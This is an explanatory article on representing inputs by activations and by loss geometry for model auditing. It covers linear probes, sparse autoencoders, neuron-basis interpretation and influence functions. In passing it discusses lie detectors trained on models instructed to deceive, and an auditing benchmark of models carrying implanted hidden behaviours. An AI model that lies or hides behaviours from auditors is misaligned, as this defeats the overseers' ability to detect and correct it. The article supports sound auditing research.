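# Representing inputs by loss geometry and by activations: what each reveals, and which suits auditing a model

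## What it means to represent an input by activations or by loss

Two common representations describe how a trained neural network handles an input. An activation representation is the vector of internal values that the network computes for that input at a chosen layer. A loss-geometry representation describes how the network's error on the input would change if someone altered its weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers use both to find out which inputs a model treats alike, and auditors use them to look for things that the model's answers may not reveal, such as a lie or a passage stored word for word from the training data. The two representations require different materials, which matters to an auditor with limited access.

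### How a language model produces activations and a loss

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Most large language models are transformers, the standard architecture according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), and they process text from left to right. Take the sentence "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", and suppose for simplicity that each word, and the year, is one token. At the token "in", the model has processed only "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in", and it assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

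To get there, the model turns each token into a vector of some fixed length d and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the running total. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, layer ℓ computes

$$h_\ell(x) = h_{\ell-1}(x) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}(x)) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell(x)).$$

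Here the attention module, Attn, mainly moves information between positions in the text. The multi-layer perceptron, MLP, transforms each position separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the running total after attention's output is added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its values are activations, which the model computes anew for every input, while the weights inside Attn and MLP stay fixed after training. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "in" into probabilities for the next token.

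The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit what actually came next. Write x for the tokens so far, y for the target token and w for all the weights. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target:

$$L(x, y; w) = -\log p(y \mid x; w).$$

If the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.6, the loss is about 0.51. If the sentence had continued with "1951", which the model had given a probability of 0.01, the loss would be about 4.6. The loss on a whole passage is the sum or average of the losses on its tokens, and training consists of lowering the average over a very large amount of text.

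It does so by means of the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The gradient g has one entry per weight, and each entry gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. For a small change δ in the weights,

$$L(w + \delta) \approx L(w) + g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta.$$

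The matrix H, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the loss and describes its curvature, which is how fast the loss bends upward as the weights move. It has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights would have a billion billion entries, too many to write out in full. A common stand-in is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to small changes in the weights.

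Curvature is useful because the gradient of the average loss is close to zero near the end of training. The gradients of individual examples need not be, since they can point in different directions and roughly cancel. Curvature then separates the directions in which the average loss rises steeply from the many in which it hardly changes. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) stress in *The Loss Kernel* that many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. For example, in a network whose neurons output either zero or their own positive input, doubling the weights leading into a neuron and halving those leading out of it changes no output. The size of a single weight, or of a single entry in the gradient, therefore means little by itself.

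### The two definitions

The activation representation is a map from an input to a vector:

$$x \mapsto h_\ell(x) \in \mathbb{R}^d.$$

Representing an input by its activations requires choosing a layer and a position in the text, or a way of combining positions. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors on four language models. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of a reply and compressed the average to 256 numbers.

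The loss-geometry representation starts from an input together with a target, and what it assigns to the pair is a whole function:

$$(x, y) \mapsto \big[\, w \mapsto L(x, y; w) \ \text{for } w \text{ near the trained weights} \,\big].$$

No computer can store that function for a large model, so researchers use summaries of it. One is the gradient at the trained weights, with or without the curvature. Another is a list of the losses on the pair at weight settings sampled near the trained ones.

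A transformer works from left to right, so its activations at "in" are the same whether the sentence continues with "1932" or "1951". The loss and its gradient differ between the two because the second definition includes y. An auditor who wants activations that reflect the false year must read them at the year itself or later.

For ordinary text, the target is the next token, which the text already contains. For a conversation, the auditor can use the model's reply. But to measure the loss on the correct answer to a dangerous question, the auditor needs that answer, whereas computing activations requires only the question.

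Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, regard the dependence on a target as a defect. They wanted to describe the network alone, but the loss also depends on the training objective and the label. Their own data paired satellite images with badly aligned maps, so the labels were noisy. Once training on such data has converged, the loss gradient mostly reflects noise that the network could not fit. They therefore differentiated the network's output rather than the loss. Suppose that one training document misprints the bridge's opening year as 1923. The loss gradient on that document will largely reflect the misprint, which gets in the way of studying how the model represents bridges but is the right thing to examine when asking what that document did to the model.

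### Why either description makes inputs comparable

A single activation vector is hard to interpret on its own. As Barez and colleagues explain, nothing in the residual stream singles out particular coordinates, and rotating them all need not change the relevant computation. The seventeenth number in the vector therefore has no fixed meaning. Rotation does change the individual numbers, but it preserves the distance between two vectors and their inner product (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results). Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1.

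A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to every pair of inputs and meets certain mathematical conditions. According to the review *Kernel methods in machine learning*, kernels are attractive partly because they make similarity precise and also supply a representation of the data. A table of how similar each input is to all the others is itself a description of the inputs, and one can use it to cluster them or draw them as a map.

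Activations represent two inputs as similar when the network gives them nearby vectors at the chosen layer. Charpiat and colleagues object that the choice of layer is arbitrary, and that combining several layers still requires an arbitrary choice of how to weight them. Comparing final outputs would avoid choosing a layer, but it is too crude because a model can give the same output for unrelated reasons. For example, it may well predict "1932" after both "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in" and "Franklin Roosevelt first won the US presidency in".

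Their alternative rests on a thought experiment. Suppose that someone adjusts the weights just enough to change the network's output on input A. How much does the output on input B change as a side effect? Let f be the output, taken as a single number for simplicity. The smallest adjustment that raises f(A) by a small amount ε is

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \frac{\nabla f(A)}{\lVert \nabla f(A) \rVert^2},$$

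where ∇f(A) is the gradient of the output on A with respect to the weights. To first order, the adjustment changes f(B) by

$$\nabla f(B) \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \, \frac{\nabla f(A) \cdot \nabla f(B)}{\lVert \nabla f(A) \rVert^2}.$$

So the side effect depends on the inner product of the two gradients, though for most purposes one uses their cosine similarity. If it is near 1, a small update aimed at A also lowers the loss on B, whereas near 0 one could retrain the network a little on A with almost no effect on B. The similarity should be high between the bridge sentence and a paraphrase of it, and low between the bridge sentence and the Roosevelt sentence, although the next token is the same in both.

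Adam and colleagues replace the single targeted adjustment with many random ones. They sample weights near the trained ones, where the training loss stays low, and record whether the losses on two inputs rise and fall together. Susceptibilities, which measure how some quantity of the model responds when an example is given more weight, rely on the same kind of sampling. It is not obvious from the definitions whether inputs that are similar in this sense also have similar activations, and Adam and colleagues call the relation between the two kinds of similarity "a key open question".

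### What each description requires

The practical demands differ more than the definitions might suggest.

| | Activation vector | Gradient | Losses at sampled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Input only | Input and target | Input and target |
| Computation per input | One forward pass | A forward and a backward pass | A forward pass for every sampled setting |
| Training data | None | None, unless one also wants the curvature of the training loss | Needed to keep the samples where the training loss is low |
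| Size of the result | Thousands of numbers in a large model | One number per weight | One number per sampled setting |

A forward pass computes the output from the input. A backward pass works from the loss back through the layers to find the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Both can be run after the original conversation. Goyal and colleagues, for example, recovered activations by feeding recorded transcripts back through the models. Sampling weights takes the most computation. Adam and colleagues needed three hours on four data-centre GPUs to compare 10,000 images using an image classifier from 2014, which is tiny by present standards.

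One can compute all three descriptions in the table without labels such as "lie" or "honest". Labels are needed when an auditor wants a verdict. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, has to learn from labelled cases. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, learns without labels, but somebody then has to work out what the directions represent.

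Activations can let an auditor label far fewer transcripts. Goyal and colleagues scored their lie detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random lie above a random honest reply (0.5 is chance). The detectors averaged 0.92 with 100 labelled transcripts and the activations of a single layer, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 labelled transcripts and no activations.

The access a company gives also limits what an auditor can compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of access an outside auditor might receive. It groups activations and gradients under "model internals", and lists the weights separately and training data in the form of summaries. An auditor cannot compute the loss on an individual training document from a summary, so one with that kind of access could compare prompts by their gradients but could not trace a behaviour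 to the documents behind it.

### What auditors want to know

Brundage and colleagues define an audit broadly, as an examination of a company's records, technology and claims against relevant standards. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower term "alignment auditing" for investigating an AI system for hidden or unintended behaviours. Activations and loss geometry are useful for auditing the model itself, and most of the work has addressed three questions.

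A false statement alone does not show that a model is deceiving. If it wrongly answers "1951" when a user asks when a bridge opened, it may simply lack the correct date. In the data that Goyal and colleagues used for training, a wrong reply counts as a lie only if the model had instructions to deceive and otherwise gets the same statement right. The auditor is looking for a gap between the information available to the model and the reply it gives, and the text of the reply may not show that gap.

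A model has memorized a training example if it fits that example better than it would have without training on it. A low loss alone does not establish this. A model may confidently predict "1932" because thousands of documents give the date, and deleting any one of them would make no difference. The same low loss on a private person's telephone number would be much stronger evidence of memorization. Auditors have to estimate whether an example was memorized, because the definition compares the model with one trained without that example, which nobody has trained.

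An auditor may need to find out whether a model contains dangerous knowledge that could be misused, for instance in cyberattacks. This is hard to test because a model can refuse to answer even when it contains the relevant knowledge. Brundage and colleagues therefore include versions of the model with few safeguards among their access types, so that refusals do not distort tests of capability. Even with such a version, Barez and colleagues point out, behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot establish that it is absent.

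Each of these concerns can raise questions about one input, the whole model or the training data, and evidence for one kind of question may be poor evidence for another. "Is this reply a lie?" is a question about one input. Each conversation provides a case, so labelled cases are fairly easy to collect, and Goyal and colleagues had about 5,000 from each language model. They also studied a property of whole models, the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Each classifier has only one such gap, so they had to build 1,650 small classifiers to train a detector for it, which is hardly practical with large language models.

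"Does this model ever lie?" is also a question about the whole model, so a detector that works on one kind of reply cannot answer it. With the most data and full access, Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on other kinds.

An auditor also has to choose which inputs to examine. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours that direct questions did not readily reveal, and had an AI agent try to identify it. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with a tool that tried many varied prompts without access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. These results suggest that finding a revealing input can be harder than interpreting it. They do not show that the activations lacked the information, because they depend on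 one fairly small agent and its skill with each tool.

Loss gradients are better suited than activations to tracing a behaviour back to the training examples that produced it, because training uses such gradients to update the weights. Activations show how the finished model processes a document, but a model can process a document well without having trained on it. Influence functions use gradients to estimate how the model would change if one training example had been given slightly more weight. The link to training is still imperfect, since an auditor usually computes a document's gradient at the final weights rather than at the weights the model had when it trained on that document.

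## Reading inputs from activations with probes and sparse autoencoders

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most common tools for turning an activation vector into a statement such as "this reply is a lie". Of the two, only probes need labelled examples.

### Fitting a linear probe

To detect false dates, an auditor first collects labelled pairs, such as "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932" and the same sentence with "1951". Because the two sentences differ only in the year, a classifier cannot separate them by topic or length. It could still learn that some years are usually false, so the false year in one pair should be the true year in another.

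The auditor then runs the model on every sentence and saves the activations at one layer. According to Barez and colleagues, early activations stay close to the input words, while late ones become increasingly specific to the task. There is no general rule for choosing a layer, so researchers usually try several and compare them on examples kept out of training. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes for 113 yes-or-no properties of text, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Their probes did best at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with 42 layers.

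Each sentence has one vector per token, but the probe takes only one vector. Kantamneni and colleagues used the last token's vector, because by then the model has processed the whole text. In the bridge sentence, that token would be the year. Averaging over all tokens makes more sense when the evidence is spread across a whole reply, but it shrinks a signal present at only one of 200 tokens to a two-hundredth of its size.

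A linear probe gives each input x a score

$$s(x) = u \cdot h_\ell(x) + c,$$

where the direction u and the constant c come from the labelled examples. The simplest choice of u is the average activation on false sentences minus the average on true ones. Logistic regression, the more usual method, turns the score into a probability $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-s(x_i)})$ and minimizes

$$-\sum_i \big[t_i \log p_i + (1-t_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \alpha \lVert u \rVert^2,$$

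with $t_i = 1$ for a false sentence and 0 for a true one. The last term discourages a large u. It matters because a vector with thousands of entries offers so much freedom that, given a few hundred examples, some direction will usually separate them however one labels them. For the same reason Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels. The difference between the two accuracies, which they call selectivity, indicates how much of the first probe's success comes from the property itself.

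To use a probe's score to classify a reply as honest or a lie, the auditor must set a threshold. AUROC doesn't require one because it depends only on how the probe ranks the replies. The auditor might choose the threshold so that only 1% of a separate set of honest replies exceed it. Even then, most flagged replies can be honest if lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are lies and the probe catches 80 of them. It will also flag about 1,000 honest replies, so more than 90% of its alarms will be false. If the new replies differ from those used to set the threshold, the share of honest replies flagged may not stay at 1%.

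### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers moved away from breaking activations into neurons, the individual units inside a network's layers, because many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated inputs. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions.

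Two concepts can share a single number if one pushes it up, the other pushes it down, and they rarely occur together. A positive value then indicates the first concept and a negative value the second. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a simple nonlinear decoder can recover both concepts almost perfectly when they are rare enough, whereas any linear decoder leaves at least half of the variation in each unexplained.

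An SAE tries to undo this sharing. Its encoder turns an activation h with d entries into a code z with many more entries, K:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}).$$

The function σ sets negative entries to zero, and training pushes most of the others to zero too. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary:

$$\hat h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i d_i.$$

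Each direction $d_i$, together with its strength $z_i$ on an input, is an SAE feature. In the standard version, training minimizes

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

averaged over the activations from a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Counting the active features would measure sparsity more directly, but the count stays constant under almost any small change, so gradient descent gets no guidance from it. The directions must also keep a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could halve every $z_i$ and double every $d_i$, which would lower the penalty without switching off a single feature.

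The penalty also shrinks the strength of features that are plainly present. Newer designs avoid this. A Top-k SAE keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, with k commonly between 32 and 150. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. Kantamneni and colleagues used published JumpReLU SAEs with up to a million features for activation vectors of 3,584 numbers.

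The features come without names, so a language model usually reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description. Kantamneni and colleagues obtained labels such as "mentions of living rooms" this way. The description is a guess from examples, and the feature may also respond to things the examples did not include.

### Hidden-state similarity and what each method can find

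An auditor can also compare activations without training anything. Hidden-state similarity is the cosine similarity between the activation vectors of two inputs at the same layer, pooled over tokens in the same way:

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = \frac{(h(A)-\mu)\cdot(h(B)-\mu)}{\lVert h(A)-\mu\rVert\,\lVert h(B)-\mu\rVert}.$$

Here μ is the average activation over many inputs. Subtracting it removes what all inputs have in common, which could otherwise make every pair look alike. This comparison needs no labels, so it is the natural baseline for an SAE, which is worth the extra effort only if it reveals something the comparison misses.

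With one known lie, the auditor could rank all other replies by their similarity to it, but the ranking does not show how two replies are alike. The bridge sentence with the wrong year will probably be much closer to the correct version than to a false statement about Franklin Roosevelt, because the two bridge sentences share nearly all their words. A probe can learn to ignore the topic, because its training examples vary the topic while keeping the label the same.

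A probe finds only what somebody thought to label. A probe for false dates may miss a model that flatters its users, and nobody will build a probe for flattery unless they suspect it. An SAE can turn up a feature that nobody was looking for, though somebody still has to notice it. In June 2026 Anthropic described two practical obstacles. An SAE processes one token at a time, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of these concern syntax or word choice, which matter little for safety. Anthropic therefore experimented with averaging the residual stream over a whole conversation turn before applying an SAE, which leaves far fewer activations to read.

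### Information that the model does not use

A probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Even a random network, which has learned nothing, may scramble its input without destroying it, so a classifier can still recover facts about the text. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that both probes and SAEs can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

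One way to test whether the model uses a property is to remove it. Amnesic probing subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h\cdot u}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u,$$

and lets the model continue from $\tilde h$. If its behaviour on a relevant task gets much worse, the model probably relied on what the auditor removed. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in another direction as well. Another test copies the component along u from an input that has the property into one that lacks it. If the model's output then shifts towards the property, the component contains information that the model uses.

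A probe that reliably flags lies is useful for some audits even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads. But the probe may have learned something that merely accompanied lies in the training examples, and it can then fail without warning when the two no longer occur together. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and for checking whether a model encodes sensitive information, but not as the basis for judging a model safe. They also caution that a probe's failure does not show that the information is absent, since the model may encode it in a way that no linear probe can read.

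### How much the features depend on the SAE

An SAE always returns features, but they may come from the SAE rather than the network. Training the same SAE twice from different random starting points is a partial test. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half the features reappear, although frequent and semantically clear ones are more stable. This is a problem for auditors, who are often looking for rare behaviour.

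One problem is that an activation can have several equally good decompositions. For example, suppose a two-dimensional dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and roughly (0.71, 0.71). The vector (2, 1) is twice the first plus the second, and also the first plus 1.41 times the third. Both codes use two features and reconstruct the vector exactly, so the training objective of a Top-k SAE with k = 2 doesn't favor either one.

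*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that this ambiguity can remain even if two runs learn an identical dictionary. The paper also changes the SAE design to reduce the ambiguity. For example, it lets features take negative values, because ordinary SAEs use much of their dictionary for pairs of opposite directions. The modified SAEs were more stable and had lower reconstruction error than standard Top-k SAEs. However, stability is only a minimum requirement, since an SAE could make the same mistake on every run.

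Testing whether SAEs find the right features requires data whose true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) constructed such data and found that their SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. Synthetic data may be a poor imitation of a language model's activations, but Shi and colleagues report a related problem in real models. SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. A good score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the concepts a network uses.

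Larger SAEs also tend to split features. A small SAE may have a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger one has separate features for its letters and digits. Dorrell (2026) argues in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* that we can't conclude from this split that the network has no general concept of base64. In an SAE that minimizes its training objective, no feature can be active only when another one is. A "digits in base64" feature alongside a general "base64" feature would break that condition, so the SAE loses the general feature whether or not the network has the general concept.

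Feature absorption has the same cause and can mislead an auditor more directly. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Their directions are at right angles, and each has a strength of 1. Using both adds 2 to the sparsity penalty, but a single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a strength of 1.41. The SAE can therefore reduce the penalty by letting the "short" feature absorb part of the general direction, and the general feature then doesn't activate on "short". Likewise, a feature labelled "threats" might miss one kind of threat because a more specific feature activates instead. Comparing the feature with a linear probe for the same concept can expose such gaps.

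An SAE also leaves a reconstruction error, $h - \hat h$. Researchers often measure its importance by substituting $\hat h$ for $h$ inside the model and checking how much the loss on text rises. The SAE can lose information an auditor needs even when the average rise is small, because something that occurs once in a million tokens contributes almost nothing to the average. Dorrell also found that real SAEs met the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data, but increasingly failed them on data further from it. This matters for audits because they often use unusual text.

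### SAE features against plain probes

These problems would matter less if SAE features still made better detectors. There was some reason to hope they would, because with few labelled examples, a classifier that uses a handful of meaningful features should be less likely to fit a chance pattern in the data than one that can draw on thousands of raw activation values.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on their 113 datasets. For each one, they found the SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted logistic regression to those. They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input according to the examples with the most similar activations. They simulated a practitioner who picks the method that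 does best on validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved results on fresh test data. They chose this test over comparing the best scores because a large enough collection of SAEs will win somewhere by luck.

SAE probes did not help when balanced data was plentiful. The practitioner would have picked one on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Nor did SAE probes help when training examples were scarce (as few as two) or one class was much rarer than the other. For mislabelled training data, where the validation labels would be wrong too, one SAE probe was compared directly with logistic regression and again showed no advantage. On eight further test sets that differed from the training data, for instance in language, the SAE probes often generalized worse.

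One possible reason is that the information about a concept is spread over many features, since SAE probes did better with more features and with SAEs that kept more features active at once. Another is that the probes used irrelevant features. In two of the three tasks examined closely, keeping only the feature that a language model judged most relevant raised the AUROC on shifted data, by 0.024 and 0.052.

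In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to auditing. When they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training data, SAEs underperformed linear probes. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 113-dataset study, called it unfair to use the same layer for every task when comparing sparse autoencoder probes with plain probes. A concept might correspond to a few clean features at some other layer, and a probe limited to a few features would lose more from the wrong layer than one that reads the whole vector. Settling this would require choosing the layer separately for each task.

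A more fundamental objection is that detecting a known property is the wrong test for SAEs. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones, and that this distinction separates the negative results from the positive ones. That is plausible, since a probe can only be trained once somebody has named the concept. But SAEs should be compared with strong baselines on discovery too. Kantamneni and colleagues first thought that SAEs were good at exposing misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, then achieved similar results with simpler methods. The auditing agent that Sheshadri and colleagues tested got little benefit from SAEs, even though its task was to discover hidden behaviours. It would also help to check whether a method that does not use activations, such as clustering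 inputs by their susceptibilities, finds the same groups of inputs as the SAE features do.

### Reading single neurons

During 2026 several researchers returned to the neurons that SAEs were meant to replace. The neurons in question are those inside the MLP modules. Unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, they have a definite identity, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately. Each neuron j has an activation $a_j$ that depends on the input and an output vector $v_j$ that is fixed after training, and the MLP adds

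$$\sum_j a_j v_j$$

to the residual stream. This looks much like an SAE's decoder, except that the dictionary is part of the model and the sum is exact. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of SAEs, and used them to trace which parts of a model cause a given behaviour.

In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made a much broader claim. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and about 7% more have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, and Cammarata credits the difference to better tools and newer models. On this account,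 many apparently mixed neurons have grown from one use into neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single job.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested related claims on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of the neurons, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. However, this test compared passages that activate a neuron with random text, and distinguishing them from closely related passages would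 be harder.

The sparsity result looks less favourable across other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, too many for anyone to read for every token. This does not contradict Arora and colleagues, because explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions.

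*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so an auditor cannot rely on a single label without looking at the context.

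If these findings hold up, they remove some of the reasons for training an SAE. Two auditors of the same model would start from the same neurons, even if they interpreted them differently, and there would be no reconstruction error. The level of detail would depend on the network instead of a chosen dictionary size. Cammarata found that a small image model might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger model had several specific neurons. But MLP neurons leave out what the attention modules contribute, and people or language models still have to describe the neurons.

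In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text without using labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labels. Auditors should therefore still begin with a probe if they can collect labelled examples. If they can't, they may do better to search the model's own neurons before training a sparse autoencoder.

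## Gradients and influence functions

Probes, SAEs and neuron descriptions all start from activations. Researchers use loss gradients mainly for training data attribution, which scores training examples by their contribution to a model's behaviour. If a model gives the wrong year for a bridge, an auditor could use these scores to look for the documents responsible.

### The effect of one training step

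Write z for an input together with its target, and g(z) for its per-example gradient vector. A training step on z with a small step size η moves the weights from w to w − ηg(z). To first order, the loss on another example z′ then changes by

$$L(z'; w - \eta\, g(z)) - L(z'; w) \approx -\eta\; g(z')\cdot g(z).$$

If the dot product is positive, training on z lowers the loss on z′. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues call z a proponent of z′ in that case, and an opponent if the dot product is negative (*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, 2020). For the sentence "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", a document with the right year should be a proponent, and one that misprints the year as 1923 will probably be an opponent.

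Their method, TracIn, adds up these effects over all the steps t that trained on z:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t\; g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z').$$

If each training step uses a single example and we measure the actual changes in the loss on z′ instead of estimating them, the totals for all training examples add up to the whole reduction in that loss during training. The estimates were close for a small classifier of handwritten digits, where their correlation with the actual changes at single steps was 0.978.

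Storing the weights at every step is impractical, so Pruthi and colleagues use a few saved checkpoints. A checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum better than the last one did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened. This is a problem for auditors, who often receive only the finished model.

The dot product also grows with the length of each gradient, so an odd document with a huge gradient can rank near the top for every query. Many methods use cosine similarity to prevent this, but this discards the estimated size of the effect.

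### Correcting for the rest of the training data

The influence function, which estimates the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight, comes from robust statistics. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive it as follows. Suppose that training has found the weights that minimize the average loss J(w) over N examples. Give z a little extra weight ε, and let w(ε) be the new minimum of J(w) + εL(z; w). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

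$$\nabla J(w(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\, g(z) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

$$H\,\frac{dw}{d\varepsilon} + g(z) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dw}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} g(z),$$

where H is the Hessian of the average loss. By the chain rule, the loss on a query z′ changes at the rate −g(z′)ᵀH⁻¹g(z). Setting ε to −1/N removes z from the training data. The influence score

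$$I(z, z') = g(z')^{\top} H^{-1} g(z)$$

is therefore N times the estimated rise in the query's loss if someone deleted z and retrained.

Influence differs from the plain dot product only in the inverse Hessian, which divides each direction's contribution by its curvature. Take a model with two weights and curvatures of 100 and 1. The query's gradient is (1, 1), document A's is (2, 0) and document B's is (0, 1). By dot product, A scores 2 and B scores 1. By influence, A scores 2/100 = 0.02 and B scores 1. A scores lower because the rest of the training data tightly constrains the first weight, so counting A more heavily in training would hardly move it. The second weight, which B affects, is barely constrained.

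The derivation assumes a unique minimum and positive curvature in every direction. Large networks have neither, and developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which for language models equals the Fisher information matrix and never has negative curvature. The damping term λ prevents division by numbers close to zero. If λ is very large, the score reduces to a multiple of the dot product.

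The damped score instead approximates the effect of fitting z a little better, starting from the final weights, with penalties for changing the model's outputs on other data and for moving the weights. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect it to miss large reorganizations of a network during training.

### Making the computation affordable

An auditor usually has a few queries and many training documents, so it is more efficient to compute (G + λI)⁻¹g(z′) once per query and then take its dot product with each training gradient. Even computing it once is hard, since older iterative methods can need thousands of steps, each taking at least as much compute as a gradient.

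K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes two simplifying assumptions. It ignores curvature between different layers, so that each layer has its own block of G. Within a layer, the gradient combines the activations coming in with the error signals coming back, and K-FAC treats these as statistically independent. The block for layer ℓ then becomes

$$G_\ell \approx A_\ell \otimes S_\ell.$$

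Here A holds the average products of pairs of incoming activations, S holds the same averages for the error signals, and ⊗ forms a large matrix from the products of every entry of A with every entry of S. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries, while A and S have a million each. The inverse of the large matrix is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹.

K-FAC often gets the curvature wrong because it calculates it along each of its main directions as an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps those directions but measures the average squared gradient along each.

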